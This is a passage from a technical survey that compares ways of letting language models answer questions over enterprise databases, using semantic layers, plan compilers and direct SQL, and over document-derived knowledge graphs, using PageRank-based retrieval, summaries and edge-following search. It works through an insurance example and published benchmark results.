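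Some systems combine a semantic layer with SQL written by the agent. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) describes an agent that sends small structured requests to a semantic layer and receives the compiled SQL with a preview of five rows. The agent uses this SQL to write the final query itself, so it can add constructions that the layer doesn't support. It may only use table names that have appeared in compiled SQL.

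### Following "sold by agent 2"

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) describes an instance of the third design in enough detail to follow one question through it. The question is what the total premiums and total loss are for each policy that agent 2 sold, listed by policy number and policyholder. The query has to use the role table twice, once for the seller and once for the policyholder. Premiums and losses are in different tables, several joins apart.

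The ontology defines HOLDS and SOLD as two separate relations from a person to a policy. Both come from the role table and differ only in role, which is PH for HOLDS and AG for SOLD. Each relation also has a human-written note on whether following it can lead from one row to several.

First the model copies phrases from the question and sorts them by type. "Total premiums" and "total loss" are quantities, "policy number" and "policy holder" are attributes, and "2" is a value. Ordinary code then matches the phrases to entries in the ontology.

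Next the code lists the permitted routes between those entries and labels each one. For the premiums, the route labeled Policy>PolicyAmount#4 runs from the policy through its coverage to the premium, while route 6 goes through the policy's location. The model can read what each route does and choose one, but it can't edit a route or combine two.

The model then fills in a plan on a form that offers only the entries and labels the code found for this question, so it cannot enter a table name or any SQL. Code checks the plan and rejects it if, for instance, it omits a quantity in the question. After a rejection, the system gives the model the reason in a new conversation and allows one more attempt.

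Finally, a program called a compiler turns the plan into an SQL query by fixed rules. It adds the condition that the role code is AG for the route from the agent, and PH for the route from the policyholder, so the model can't omit either condition. A last check blocks the finished SQL if it breaks a declared rule, but lets through any query it can't analyze.

The same plan always produces the same SQL, which makes mistakes easier to trace, but the plan itself can be wrong. If the model chooses the route through the policy's location when the question is about coverage, the compiler produces a valid but wrong query.

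### How a join multiplies money

The question about agent 2 contains a trap that catches people as well as models. Suppose policy P-17 has two premiums of $100 and three losses of $50. The correct totals are $200 and $150. A query that joins the policy to its premiums and its losses in one step pairs every premium with every loss:

| Row | Premium | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | first, $100 | first, $50 |
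| 2 | first, $100 | second, $50 |
| 3 | first, $100 | third, $50 |
| 4 | second, $100 | first, $50 |
| 5 | second, $100 | second, $50 |
| 6 | second, $100 | third, $50 |
| Total | $600 | $300 |

In general, *m* premiums and *n* losses give *mn* rows, so the premium total is *n* times too large and the loss total *m* times too large. Adding up only distinct amounts doesn't help, because it would count the two equal premiums once and the three equal losses once, for totals of $100 and $50. None of these queries causes an error, and $600 is a believable premium.

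The remedy is to add up each quantity separately and join the totals afterwards. With simplified table names, the SQL looks like this:

```
WITH p AS (SELECT policy_id, SUM(amount) AS total
           FROM premium GROUP BY policy_id),
     l AS (SELECT policy_id, SUM(amount) AS total
           FROM loss GROUP BY policy_id)
SELECT policy.number, p.total, l.total
FROM policy
LEFT JOIN p ON p.policy_id = policy.id
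LEFT JOIN l ON l.policy_id = policy.id
```

Each subquery returns one row per policy, so the final join does not duplicate rows. Ai's compiler uses this layout whenever a quantity has a finer level of detail than the requested output. If the compiler cannot safely convert one level into the other, it returns no SQL.

Small test databases hide the error, because a faulty query still gives the right totals when a policy has one premium and one loss. The ACME data has only a couple of rows per table, so a faulty query can match the reference answer by luck. Ai therefore made altered copies of the data, with extra rows that should have no effect on the correct answer. In one example, a faulty query's result rose from 2 to 3, while the correct query still returned 2. Two of the benchmark's own reference answers contained the same fault.

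Ai also wrote nine queries with deliberate errors of this kind. Eight gave a different result on the altered data, and the checker flagged all nine and passed four correct queries. This is good evidence that the checker catches the errors Ai anticipated, but little evidence that it catches others.

### The ACME tests in order

Three teams have published comparisons on the ACME data that together cover all three designs. Their percentages don't form a single trend because the teams used different questions and counted success differently.

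| Test | Questions | Model | SQL from table definitions | Through a graph or semantic layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequeda and colleagues, 2023 | 43 | GPT-4 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Ganz and Perigaud, original tables | 11 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Same, original tables | 11 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Same, three tables added | 11 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
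| Same, three tables added | 11 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Ai, right on all three runs | 38 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 97.4% |

Sequeda and colleagues chose 13 of the 199 tables in a standard insurance data model and wrote 43 questions, ranging from simple lists to ratios of losses to premiums. They gave GPT-4 each question with either the table definitions or the ontology, and told it to return only a query. Software ran each query and compared the result with that of an expert's query. The team repeated this over several weeks in the autumn of 2023.

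The graph's gain was largest, at 45.6 points, on simple questions that needed few tables. On questions that needed more than four tables, GPT-4 never gave a correct answer in SQL, and it answered 36% to 39% of them correctly through the graph. Across the whole set, it never produced a correct query for 27 of the 43 questions in SQL, compared with five through the graph. In SQL the model invented columns, filtered on values that didn't exist and made up joins. The team found no invented kinds or relations in the graph queries, but some skipped a step in a path or followed a relation backwards. Two of the three researchers later added a check that compares graph queries with the ontology.

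The threefold gain matches the "3x" figure that Neo4j advertises, but the graph and SQL sides of the test did not have the same information. The ontology has a relation labeled "sold by agent". The table definitions have a code column but no list of codes, so a model writing SQL had to guess that it needed the value AG. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call their result predictable for this reason, but argue that nobody had measured the size of the effect. All three worked for data.world, and their conclusion recommends investing in a data catalog built on a knowledge graph.

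By 2026 much of the gap had closed. Ganz and Perigaud ran 11 of the ACME questions 20 times each and compared the results with a test dbt Labs had run in 2023. The accuracy of SQL written directly from the original tables rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 to 64.5% with both newer models. The semantic layer reached 72.7%. It was right every time on eight questions and never on the other three. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains that it failed on those three because they require joins the layer can't express.

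With direct SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex answered those three questions correctly in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs. A company that used only the semantic layer would have received an error message for each of them. Ganz and Perigaud think an error message is the better kind of failure, because a mistake in direct SQL looks like a plausible number. They are surely right about figures that go to an auditor, but someone exploring data might prefer an answer they can check.

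A language model then designed three extra tables that joined some of the originals. These were enough for the semantic layer to answer all 11 questions. The layer's scores rose to 98.2% and 100%, and the scores for direct SQL on the improved tables rose to 90.0% and 84.1%.

These figures come from a company testing its own product, with tables designed for the questions it asked. The test had only 11 questions, so one that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by nine points, and the difference between 90.0% and 98.2% is less than one question. Even on questions that the semantic layer could answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% in a preliminary round on the original tables, well behind the smaller Sonnet 4.6. MetricFlow guarantees a correct query only if the model chooses the right measure and grouping.

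Ai counted a question as solved only if the system answered it correctly in all three runs. The compiler system solved 37 of 38 questions, and direct SQL solved 21. Across the 114 attempts, the compiler system was right 113 times and returned nothing once. Direct SQL was right 78 times, or 68%, close to Ganz and Perigaud's 64.5%, and wrong 29 times. Its other seven answers were right on this data, but the queries behind them looked likely to fail on other data. The compiler system solved 36 questions when GPT-5.4 made the plans and 35 when Gemini 3.6 Flash did.

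The compiler system solved every question that direct SQL solved, plus 16 more. If the two were equally likely to win each of those 16 questions, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 33,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but other factors could explain the difference. Ai developed the compiler while examining these same questions and had no new ones to test it on. The system received an ontology and a mapping that direct SQL lacked, and it could retry after a rejection, which it did in 10 of the 114 runs. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the cases that a direct comparison of results couldn't settle.

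Ai also removed six of the 44 questions after seeing the systems' outputs. Two had faulty reference answers, three had reference queries that failed or miscalculated in the test database, and one was open to dispute. With all 44 included, the result is 38 against 22, so the exclusions don't account for the lead. But the ACME questions have been public since 2023, and any of these models may have been trained on them. Nobody can rerun the whole study because the test databases are missing from its archive.

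### What good tables add

Ganz and Perigaud's figures roughly separate the effect of table design from that of the semantic layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three better tables raised direct SQL's score by 25.5 points, and switching to the semantic layer on the same tables added 8.2 more. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the gains were 19.6 and 15.9 points. On this small test, better tables helped more than the semantic layer did, although the layer came closer to a perfect score and its errors are easier to notice.

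If the insurer added a table with one row per policy and columns called policyholder, selling_agent, total_premiums and total_loss, a model could answer the question about agent 2 with a single filter. It would have no role codes to decipher, and the premiums and losses would already be added up correctly. The column names would provide much of the information that the graph supplied for the original ACME tables.

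This approach is limited because somebody has to foresee the questions. If the claims department next wants losses by plumber or by month, it needs another table or a more complicated query. Queries can combine the parts of an ontology with declared relations in ways that nobody planned, if a permitted route exists. Which approach takes less work probably depends on how varied the questions are, and none of the ACME tests measured that.

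### What written definitions add

Some of the graph's benefit comes simply from writing the information down. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested this without a graph or a compiler. They gave three models a retail database of 25 tables and 99 scored questions, first with only the table definitions and then with an added document of about 2,200 tokens that an analyst had written in ordinary prose.

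| Model | Table definitions alone | With the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The document explained conventions that a new colleague would have to ask about. "Sales" meant online sales unless the question specified otherwise. The stock table held daily snapshots, so adding up its rows counted the same goods every day. Models without the document produced totals about a thousand times too large. The data ended on 31 December 2009, so "last quarter" had to mean the last quarter of 2009.

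The models differed little in either condition, and the document mattered more than the choice of model. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer, but they tested a plain text document that any company could write for itself. The document's author already knew the data set, though not the final wording of the questions. Even with the document, about a third of the answers were wrong, often where a question needed a statistical measure that the document didn't define.

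The way in which the model sees an ontology also matters. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, built a knowledge graph for an archive of brain scans and wrote 21 questions with the researchers who use it. They presented the same ontology to language models in eight forms, and measured how often the resulting SPARQL query returned the right answer. These are the best results for each form:

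| Form of the ontology | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Complete, with readable names, types and comments | 100% |
| Without comments and labels | 81% |
| Three condensed lists that keep the names | 62% to 71% |
| Plain list of triples | 48% |
| Two versions with generic identifiers instead of names | 5% and 19% |

Fitch and Kurtz give the lowest score as 10% in their review of earlier work and 5% in their results. Either way, the models failed almost completely once the relation hasHandedness lost its name, even though the graph's structure was the same. A comment in the ontology also lists the relation's possible values, such as "Left" and "Ambidextrous", so a model can see what to put in a filter. The insurer could list the values of its role codes in the same way.

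The complete ontology took about 17,600 tokens, ten times as many as the shortest version, so shortening an ontology to save tokens can do more harm than good. But Fitch and Kurtz overstate their case when they rank the form of the ontology above the choice of model. Even with each model's most favorable settings, their results range from 24% for the smallest model to 100% for the best. All the models came from the Qwen3 family and ran on local machines.

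The same study compared SPARQL with SQL. Fitch and Kurtz automatically converted the ontology into a relational database with the same data, names and comments, and the best SQL score was 57%. The graph was a stored copy of the metadata, so the comparison does not cover virtual graphs. It is a fairer test of the graph form than ACME because the SQL side had most of the knowledge it lacked there. The graph still had an advantage because the team had refined the ontology and the questions together until SPARQL queries worked, while nobody had designed the SQL tables by hand. Fitch and Kurtz expect that a good designer would narrow the gap. They also cite an experiment by Vejvar and Fujimoto in which SQL beat SPARQL, 29.7% to 17.2%, when models had only terse descriptions of the data.

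### What the compiler adds

Pan and colleagues ran the comparison that best isolates the compiler's effect. They gave one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the same 606 requests about development statistics and air quality with different kinds of help. In the first three rows below, the model wrote its query directly from what it had read. In the last row, it used the same ontology to make a plan, which software then checked and compiled.

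| What the model had | Requests handled correctly | Share of returned results that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table structure | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| Business documents | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| Ontology as text | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Ontology, with plans checked and compiled | 95.9% | 5.5% |

With the ontology, the model scored more than twice as high as it did with only the table structure, but half of its results were still wrong. Checking and compiling added another 44 points, so on these figures they contributed more than the ontology did.

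The test's design explains part of that second gain. About a quarter of the requests had no valid answer or needed clarification first, and the correct response was to decline or ask, so a system that always returned a number could score at most about 75%. Vanna, which lets an agent use database tools, returned a result for almost every request and got 43.4% right. The planning step would raise scores less on tests with only answerable questions. The team also built the winning system and used another OpenAI model to construct the references for scoring. Still, real users do ask questions that the data can't answer, and the ACME tests mostly leave these out.

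Pan and colleagues' result also bears on Rumiantsau and Fokeev's claim that their plain document gives a lower bound on what a compiled semantic layer could do. The claim seems plausible for questions within the layer's scope, but it fails for questions outside it, such as the three ACME questions that scored 0%.

### Larger databases

ACME's 13 tables fit easily into a model's context, but Ganz and Perigaud warn that loading every table definition isn't practical for larger databases. At LinkedIn, which has millions of tables, the agent must first find the right ones. Dave and colleagues describe the company's knowledge graph, whose nodes are tables and columns, with descriptions, sample values, past queries and staff jargon attached. The agent uses the graph to find the data, which stays in the original tables. In LinkedIn's own tests, using the full graph instead of table definitions alone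 raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from about 9% to 48% and cut the rate of invented table and column names from about 23% to 1%.

Kim and colleagues report a much higher figure for their mixed design, which solved 515 of 547 tasks (94.15%) on Spider2-snow, a public benchmark. Its databases are large and realistic, with obscure column names, which makes it a harder setting than ACME. But people wrote a semantic layer for each database by hand, and the systems that the design beat by the widest margins had no such layer and used older models. Kim and colleagues warn that descriptions written with a benchmark in view can turn into hints about its answers. On the smallest group of databases, their system solved only 10 of 18 tasks.

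A compiler also takes a lot of work to build, since someone must write the ontology, the mapping, the rules for building SQL and the tests, and extend them whenever they don't cover a legitimate question. Ai recommends it where definitions are stable, questions often cross many tables, and a believable wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. For simple or occasional questions, Ai suggests giving the model good written definitions and letting it write SQL. Ganz and Perigaud likewise use the semantic layer first and fall back on direct SQL for questions it doesn't cover. If the insurer did this, its staff would need to see whether a loss total came from the semantic layer or from direct SQL before putting it in a report.

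## Finding evidence in a graph built from documents

Company tables have fixed columns, so a query can specify exactly which data to fetch. A graph built from letters, contracts and reports is looser, with errors and gaps in its triples. Most methods for searching such a graph therefore start from a few points that resemble the question, rather than depending on an exact query. They collect what is connected to those points and give the model triples, summaries or the original passages to read.

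| Method | How it searches | What the model reads | Questions it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HippoRAG 2 | Spreads weight outwards from triples that match the question | Original passages | Facts scattered over several documents |
| LinearRAG | Spreads weight through sentences that share names | Original passages | The same, when extracted relations are unreliable |
| LightRAG | Looks up similar things and similar relations | Descriptions of both, with passages | One thing and its surroundings, or a theme |
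| Microsoft GraphRAG (global search) | Answers from summaries of groups of nodes, then merges the answers | Summaries | The collection as a whole |
| Edge-by-edge search | The model chooses which edge to follow next | Triples | A chain of named relations |
| Graph query | The database matches an exact pattern | The query's result | Exact facts, lists and counts |

### Spreading weight from a claim

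HippoRAG 2 and LinearRAG both use personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Picture someone walking at random through the insurer's graph, starting at claim C-9. At each step the walker either follows a randomly chosen edge or jumps back to C-9, which is the seed. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, write the calculation like this, with small changes of notation:

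```
v(k+1) = (1 − d) · s + d · v(k) · T
```

Here v(k) lists every node's score after k steps. The list s holds the starting weights, so with C-9 as the only seed, it has a 1 for C-9 and zeros elsewhere. T holds the chance of moving from each node to each other node. The damping factor, d, is the chance of following an edge instead of jumping back.

The insurer's four original triples link P-17 to C-9, Agent 2, Ana Ruiz and house H-4. The calculation has to ignore the direction of the edges because SOLD runs from Agent 2 to P-17. A walk that followed the edges' direction could go from C-9 to P-17 and on to H-4, but it would never reach Agent 2.

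Let d be 0.5 and let p be P-17's score. P-17 has four edges, so each neighbor receives half of a quarter of p, or p/8. C-9 also receives 0.5 from the jumps back. Each neighbor's only edge leads to P-17, which therefore receives half of their combined score:

```
p = 0.5 × (0.5 + 4 × p/8) = 0.25 + 0.25p
```

This gives p = 1/3, and the other scores follow:

| Node | Score |
| --- | --- |
| C-9 | 0.542 |
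| P-17 | 0.333 |
| Agent 2 | 0.042 |
| Ana Ruiz | 0.042 |
| H-4 | 0.042 |

The method finds the policy even though the question doesn't mention P-17. But it gives the seller, the holder and the house the same score, because it uses the edges but not their names. To answer the question, the model still has to read the relation SOLD or the sales list.

The damping factor controls how far the weight spreads. At 0.85, a common setting, P-17 would score 0.459 and overtake C-9 at 0.248, and each of the three outer nodes would rise to 0.098. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) uses 0.5 to keep the search near its starting points. *NodeRAG* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses 0.5 and stops the calculation after two steps. In the insurer's graph, that would leave 0.5625 on C-9, 0.25 on P-17 and 0.0625 on each outer node.

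### From the question to the passages

HippoRAG 2, described in *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025), uses PageRank to choose passages. Its graph starts with triples that a language model extracts from every passage, with no ontology limiting relation names. The software adds a node for each passage and links it to every phrase extracted from it. It also links phrases whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.8, so "burst pipe" and "broken pipe" can be neighbors.

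In the graph for one test collection, 1.13 million of the 1.40 million edges were these similarity links, which record a resemblance rather than a fact from a document. An insurer would want to check that the software had not linked P-17 to P-71 as similar.

When a question arrives, the search has five steps:

1. The software embeds the question and finds the five triples closest to it.
2. A language model reads those triples and keeps up to four that seem relevant.
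3. The phrases in the remaining triples become seeds, five at most. Every passage also becomes a seed, weighted by its similarity to the question and then multiplied by 0.05.
4. The software runs PageRank with a damping factor of 0.5.
5. The answering model reads the passages with the highest scores.

One test question was "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" The triples closest to the question included his birthplace, his birth date and his job as a soccer player. The filter kept "born in Montebello" and "born in New York", so Montebello became a seed although the question doesn't mention it. The passage on Montebello, which places the village in Rockland County, came third in the results. Passage retrieval alone had ranked Horton Park in Minnesota second and the English county of Hertfordshire third, apparently because their names resemble words in the question.

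This method suits questions that require linking facts from different documents. The model also reads the original wording. If the triple for the plumber records that Leo Park repaired H-4, the search may still retrieve the letter in which Ana Ruiz writes that he "has not repaired it".

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the search had missed at least one needed passage. In 7 of them, the first step found no phrase from the right documents, and after the model's filter that number rose to 26. In 18 cases the filter left no triples, so the software fell back on ordinary passage retrieval. In half of the sample, PageRank ranked the wrong passages too high even though at least half of the seeds came from the right documents. For example, when asked who the grandmother of Philippe, Duke of Orléans was, the system found the passage about Philippe but missed the other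 one it needed.

The graph itself was rarely the problem. In 98 of the 100 cases, the immediate neighbors of the starting nodes included at least one phrase from the right documents. The filter is harder to justify, since removing it lowered the share of needed passages found by less than one point on average.

### Starting in the wrong place

The choice of starting points matters much more. A search that matched only the names in a question to nodes found 74.6% of the needed passages on three multi-hop tests, compared with 87.1% when it matched the whole question to triples. A triple includes a relation as well as names, so it can match more of the question's meaning.

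Embeddings are also poor at matching exact identifiers, so a search for the insurer's claim C-9 may start from C-8 and return well-connected passages about the wrong claim. Xu and colleagues search for exact names as well as similar texts. When they removed exact matching, accuracy on one test fell by about two points and the model had to read considerably more. They use names only as starting points in the graph and never give them to the model as evidence, because a name alone contains no facts.

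*LiteRAG* (2026) adjusts its search to how well the starting points match the question. It applies a stricter test before moving to another node when the match is good, and explores more widely when it is poor. This is a sensible response to a vague question, but a strong match to the wrong claim would start the search in the wrong place and keep it narrow.

### Hubs that flood the results

A hub is a node with many edges. Suppose the insurer's graph has a node for "water damage", linked to C-9 and to 500 other claims that have no further edges. Half the weight that leaves C-9 along its edges now goes to that node. P-17's score falls from 0.333 to 0.160, below the 0.173 for "water damage", and Agent 2's falls from 0.042 to 0.020. Passages about other people's leaks may then push the sales list out of the results.

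Lau and colleagues give the example "Which university did Marie Curie's doctoral advisor attend?" The search should go from Curie to Gabriel Lippmann and then to the École Normale Supérieure. In a graph with fixed edge weights, an edge from Curie to a general topic such as radioactivity can take most of the search's weight before it reaches the university. The search then looks half successful, because it returns the passage about Curie but not the one with the answer. *SemFlowRAG* (2026) attributes this failure to treating general concepts and specific evidence alike, and lowers the chance of moving to an abstract node.

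Another remedy is to penalize nodes by their number of edges. When LiteRAG considers a move from node u to node v, it multiplies v's score by this factor:

```
penalty(u, v) = 1 / (1 + δ · log(1 + degree(v)) · ω(u, v))
```

The degree of v is its number of edges, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The value of ω depends on whether the two nodes belong to the same closely linked group, so that a hub within one topic is penalized less than a hub that joins unrelated topics. If δ and ω are both 1 and the logarithm is natural, the factor is 0.38 for P-17, which has four edges, and 0.14 for "water damage", which has 501. MemGraphRAG also reduces the starting weight of generic nodes by dividing each node's weight by the logarithm of its degree plus one.

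Such a penalty can also hide the right answer. If Agent 2 has sold a thousand policies, Agent 2 is also a hub, but that node is needed to answer who sold one of them.

CatRAG, which Lau and colleagues built on HippoRAG 2, adjusts the graph's edge weights for each question before running PageRank. It bases the adjustments on a language model's ratings of edges as irrelevant, weak, high or direct for that question. CatRAG also adds the names in the question as weak extra seeds and strengthens the links to passages that support the filtered triples.

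The model rates only edges that leave a seed. If C-9 were the insurer's only seed, the model would rate the edge to P-17 but not the SOLD and HOLDS edges. But if the triple "C-9 FILED UNDER P-17" survived the filter, P-17 would also be a seed, and the model could rate the seller's edge above the holder's.

### Linking names without relations

Many of the problems described so far come from relations that a language model extracted badly or missed. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids errors like the plumber's false repair by extracting no relations.

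LinearRAG splits each passage into sentences and uses a small program for recognizing names to find the entities. The graph has nodes for entities, sentences and passages. An edge means only that a sentence or passage contains the entity, so building the graph doesn't require a language model.

The first stage of the search looks for entities that connect the question to its answer. The software matches the names in the question to entities and gives each sentence a score for its similarity to the question. It then repeats this update, usually no more than four times:

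```
a(t) = max( Mᵀ (σ ⊙ M a(t−1)), a(t−1) )
```

The list a(t) holds each entity's score after t rounds, M records which sentences mention which entities, σ holds the sentences' similarity scores, and ⊙ means item-by-item multiplication. Each round passes an entity's score to the sentences that mention it, multiplies it by each sentence's similarity to the question, and passes the result to the other entities in that sentence.

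Suppose C-9 starts with a score of 1. The sentence in Ana Ruiz's letter that mentions both C-9 and P-17 has a similarity of 0.6, so P-17 gets 0.6 in the first round. A line in the sales list with P-17 and Agent 2 has a similarity of 0.5, so Agent 2 gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the second. After each round, the software drops new entities that score below a threshold, which limits how far the search spreads. With a threshold of 0.4, it would drop Agent 2.

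In the second stage, the software runs PageRank over entities and passages, using the scores from the first stage as starting weights, and gives the highest-ranked passages to the model. These passages state the relations in full, so the model can read who sold the policy and who holds it.

Zhuang and colleagues compared LinearRAG with HippoRAG 2 on the question "What nationality is Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy's husband?" HippoRAG 2's graph had no triple for the marriage. The first passage HippoRAG 2 retrieved stated that Frederick Barbarossa was elected king of Germany, but none of the others connected him with Beatrice, and the model answered "French". LinearRAG found a sentence that described Beatrice as empress "by marriage to Frederick Barbarossa", followed his name to the sentence about his election, and reached the answer, Germany.

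Zhuang and colleagues conclude that extracting relations is unnecessary. That holds for finding passages, but a company that also wants to count claims or apply rules about who may sell what needs named relations.

LinearRAG can also link things that have little to do with each other. It splits text into sentences at punctuation, so it could treat a sales list without punctuation as one sentence and connect every policy in it to every salesperson. A general program for recognizing names may also fail to recognize "P-17" as a name, and the search would then lose the link between the claim form and the sales list.

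### Looking up things and relations

LightRAG (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) combines the graph with ordinary vector search, which compares embeddings. When a language model builds the graph, it also writes a description of each entity and relation and adds keywords to the relations. When a user asks a question, a language model extracts specific and general keywords from it.

Zhou and colleagues use three search modes. The specific mode finds the things that best match the specific keywords, collects the relations attached to them, and picks the passages in which both ends of those relations appear together most often. The general mode starts with the relations that match the general keywords, then collects the things they connect and the passages they came from. The hybrid mode does both. The model then receives the descriptions of the things and relations along with the passages.

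For the question about C-9, the specific keyword would be "claim C-9" and the general one might be "policy sales". The specific mode finds C-9 and its relation to P-17, but doesn't reach Agent 2, which is one step further. The general mode looks for relations about sales, but the insurer's graph has thousands of SOLD edges with nearly identical descriptions. The model gets the answer only if P-17's SOLD edge happens to rank near the top, or if the specific mode also picks P-17 as a starting point.

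LightRAG is better suited to questions about one thing and its surroundings, such as "What do we know about house H-4?", or about a theme that the relations describe. It works less well when a thing has many neighbors, because the search collects irrelevant relations. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues on medical questions, LightRAG and the first HippoRAG supplied a larger share of the needed evidence than passage retrieval did, but more of what they supplied was irrelevant.

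Microsoft GraphRAG has a similar mode called local search. It finds the things that match the question, collects their relations and related passages, and adds summaries of the groups they belong to. Microsoft's *Query Engine* recommends it for questions about specific things, such as what healing properties chamomile has.

### Answering from summaries

Local search can't answer "What problems do tenants and landlords keep reporting?" because the evidence is spread over hundreds of letters and no single entity is a good starting point. For such questions, *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the mode that Microsoft calls global search.

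Before anyone asks a question, a language model builds the graph and writes short descriptions of its things and relations. An algorithm called Leiden then divides the nodes into communities, which are groups whose members have more links to each other than to the rest of the graph. It keeps dividing each community until it can't divide any further, and every level of the resulting hierarchy covers the whole graph. The insurer's graph might have a community for houses and their policies, with a smaller one inside it for burst pipes.

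A language model writes a summary of every community, starting with the smallest. If the material for a larger community is too long, shorter summaries of its parts replace some of the detail. For about a million tokens of podcast transcripts, this produced 34 summaries at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest.

When a question arrives, global search works through the summaries at a chosen level:

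1. The software shuffles the summaries and divides them into batches, so that the relevant ones don't all end up in one batch.
2. A language model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100.
3. The software discards answers that score 0 and sorts the rest from most to least helpful.
4. It adds them to a new context until the context is full, and the model writes the final answer from these.

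Edge and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. It usually preferred global search to passage retrieval for coverage and variety, but found the answers from passage retrieval more direct. Results were mixed on whether an answer helped the reader reach an informed judgment. The model's explanations suggested that specific examples, quotes and citations mattered here, and summaries tend to lose these.

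Facts are lost as early as the first summaries. If a small community has too much material for one prompt, the software adds the relations between the best-connected nodes first. Tom Vale has one edge, to H-4, so his tenancy is among the first facts dropped when the prompt is full. The date he moved out could decide claim C-9, but an answer from summaries may never mention it. A partial answer with a low score can also be left out of the final context.

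Summaries can keep errors even when they drop details. If extraction has turned "has not repaired it" into a repair, the summary may state that Leo Park repaired the house, and a higher-level summary may repeat it. Zhuang and colleagues warn that such errors grow at higher levels. In their tests, Edge and colleagues merged things by exact name, which would combine the two Ana Ruizes into one person. They note that the system copes well with duplicate nodes because these usually fall into the same community, but that doesn't help when one node stands for two people.

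Microsoft's *DRIFT Search* describes a mode between global and local search. It starts from community information, uses that to refine the question into detailed follow-up questions, and produces a ranked hierarchy of questions and answers. This would suit an investigator at the insurer who begins with "Why are water claims rising?" and wants to identify particular houses.

### Following edges one at a time

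A language model can also choose the route through the graph itself, as in ToG (Think-on-Graph), one of the systems Zhou and colleagues compare. ToG extracts names from the question and links each to the closest node. The model then reads a list of the relations at each node and picks the promising ones, does the same with the nodes they connect to, and repeats the process from there.

On the insurer's graph, the model starts at C-9, where it can follow only one relation, FILED UNDER, which leads to P-17. At P-17 it can follow HOLDS, SOLD or COVERS. It picks SOLD and reaches Agent 2. PageRank couldn't separate the seller from the holder, but the model can because it reads the relation names before it chooses. The route also gives an auditor a list of the edges the model followed.

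Having a model follow edges through the graph works well when the question corresponds to a chain of clear relations. It is slow because the model has to read and choose at every step, and an early mistake misdirects the rest of the search. At a hub with thousands of edges, software has to shorten the list before the model sees it and may remove the right edge.

If the graph has no edge recording who sold P-17, the model gets only the holder and the house, and it may answer Ana Ruiz. It would help to instruct the model to report that the graph lists no seller, or to give it a tool that opens the original passages. ToG gives the model only triples, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests, methods that relied on graph structure alone did poorly on most question sets.

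DALK, another system in the same comparison, looks for paths between the things a question mentions and uses a language model to discard irrelevant paths. This suits questions such as "How is Leo Park connected to claim C-9?", where the path runs from the plumber through H-4 and P-17 to the claim. However, a short path through a hub can join almost any two nodes, so the insurer would learn very little from a path through "water damage".

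The agent can also write a graph query, like the one in Cypher that returned Agent 2. Such a query needs fixed relation names, which an ontology provides. In a graph like HippoRAG 2's, one document may yield "sold", another "arranged" and a third "was the broker for", and a query for SOLD would miss two of them.

Graph queries work well for counts and complete lists. For example, a query can count the March claims that concerned empty houses, which a method that returns only the five best passages can't do, however good its ranking. But if extraction missed some claims and they are missing from the graph, the count will be too low and no error message will appear.

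## Choosing between passage search, repeated search, long context and a graph

Whether a graph finds better evidence than ordinary passage retrieval depends mostly on the question. The insurer's staff might ask four kinds:

- a single fact, such as the date on which policy P-17 began
- a multi-hop question, such as who sold the policy behind claim C-9
- a count or complete list, such as how many March claims concerned empty houses
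- a theme, such as what tenants and landlords keep complaining about

The evidence is best for questions about single facts and multi-hop questions. Evidence on counting questions comes mainly from vendors, and evidence on questions about themes comes largely from tests in which one language model judges another's answers.

### Seven methods on the same documents

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared passage retrieval with six other methods. All seven searched the same documents, in passages of about 256 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. Llama 3.1 then wrote every answer from what each method had retrieved. Most of the published results come from its 8-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards.

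Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, mostly for single facts. HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG have multi-hop questions, and NovelQA has questions about novels. The first two columns give F1, which here measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. The other two give the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | NovelQA |
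| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| RAPTOR, a tree of summaries | 60.0 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 39.2 |
| Triples with their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 37.8 |

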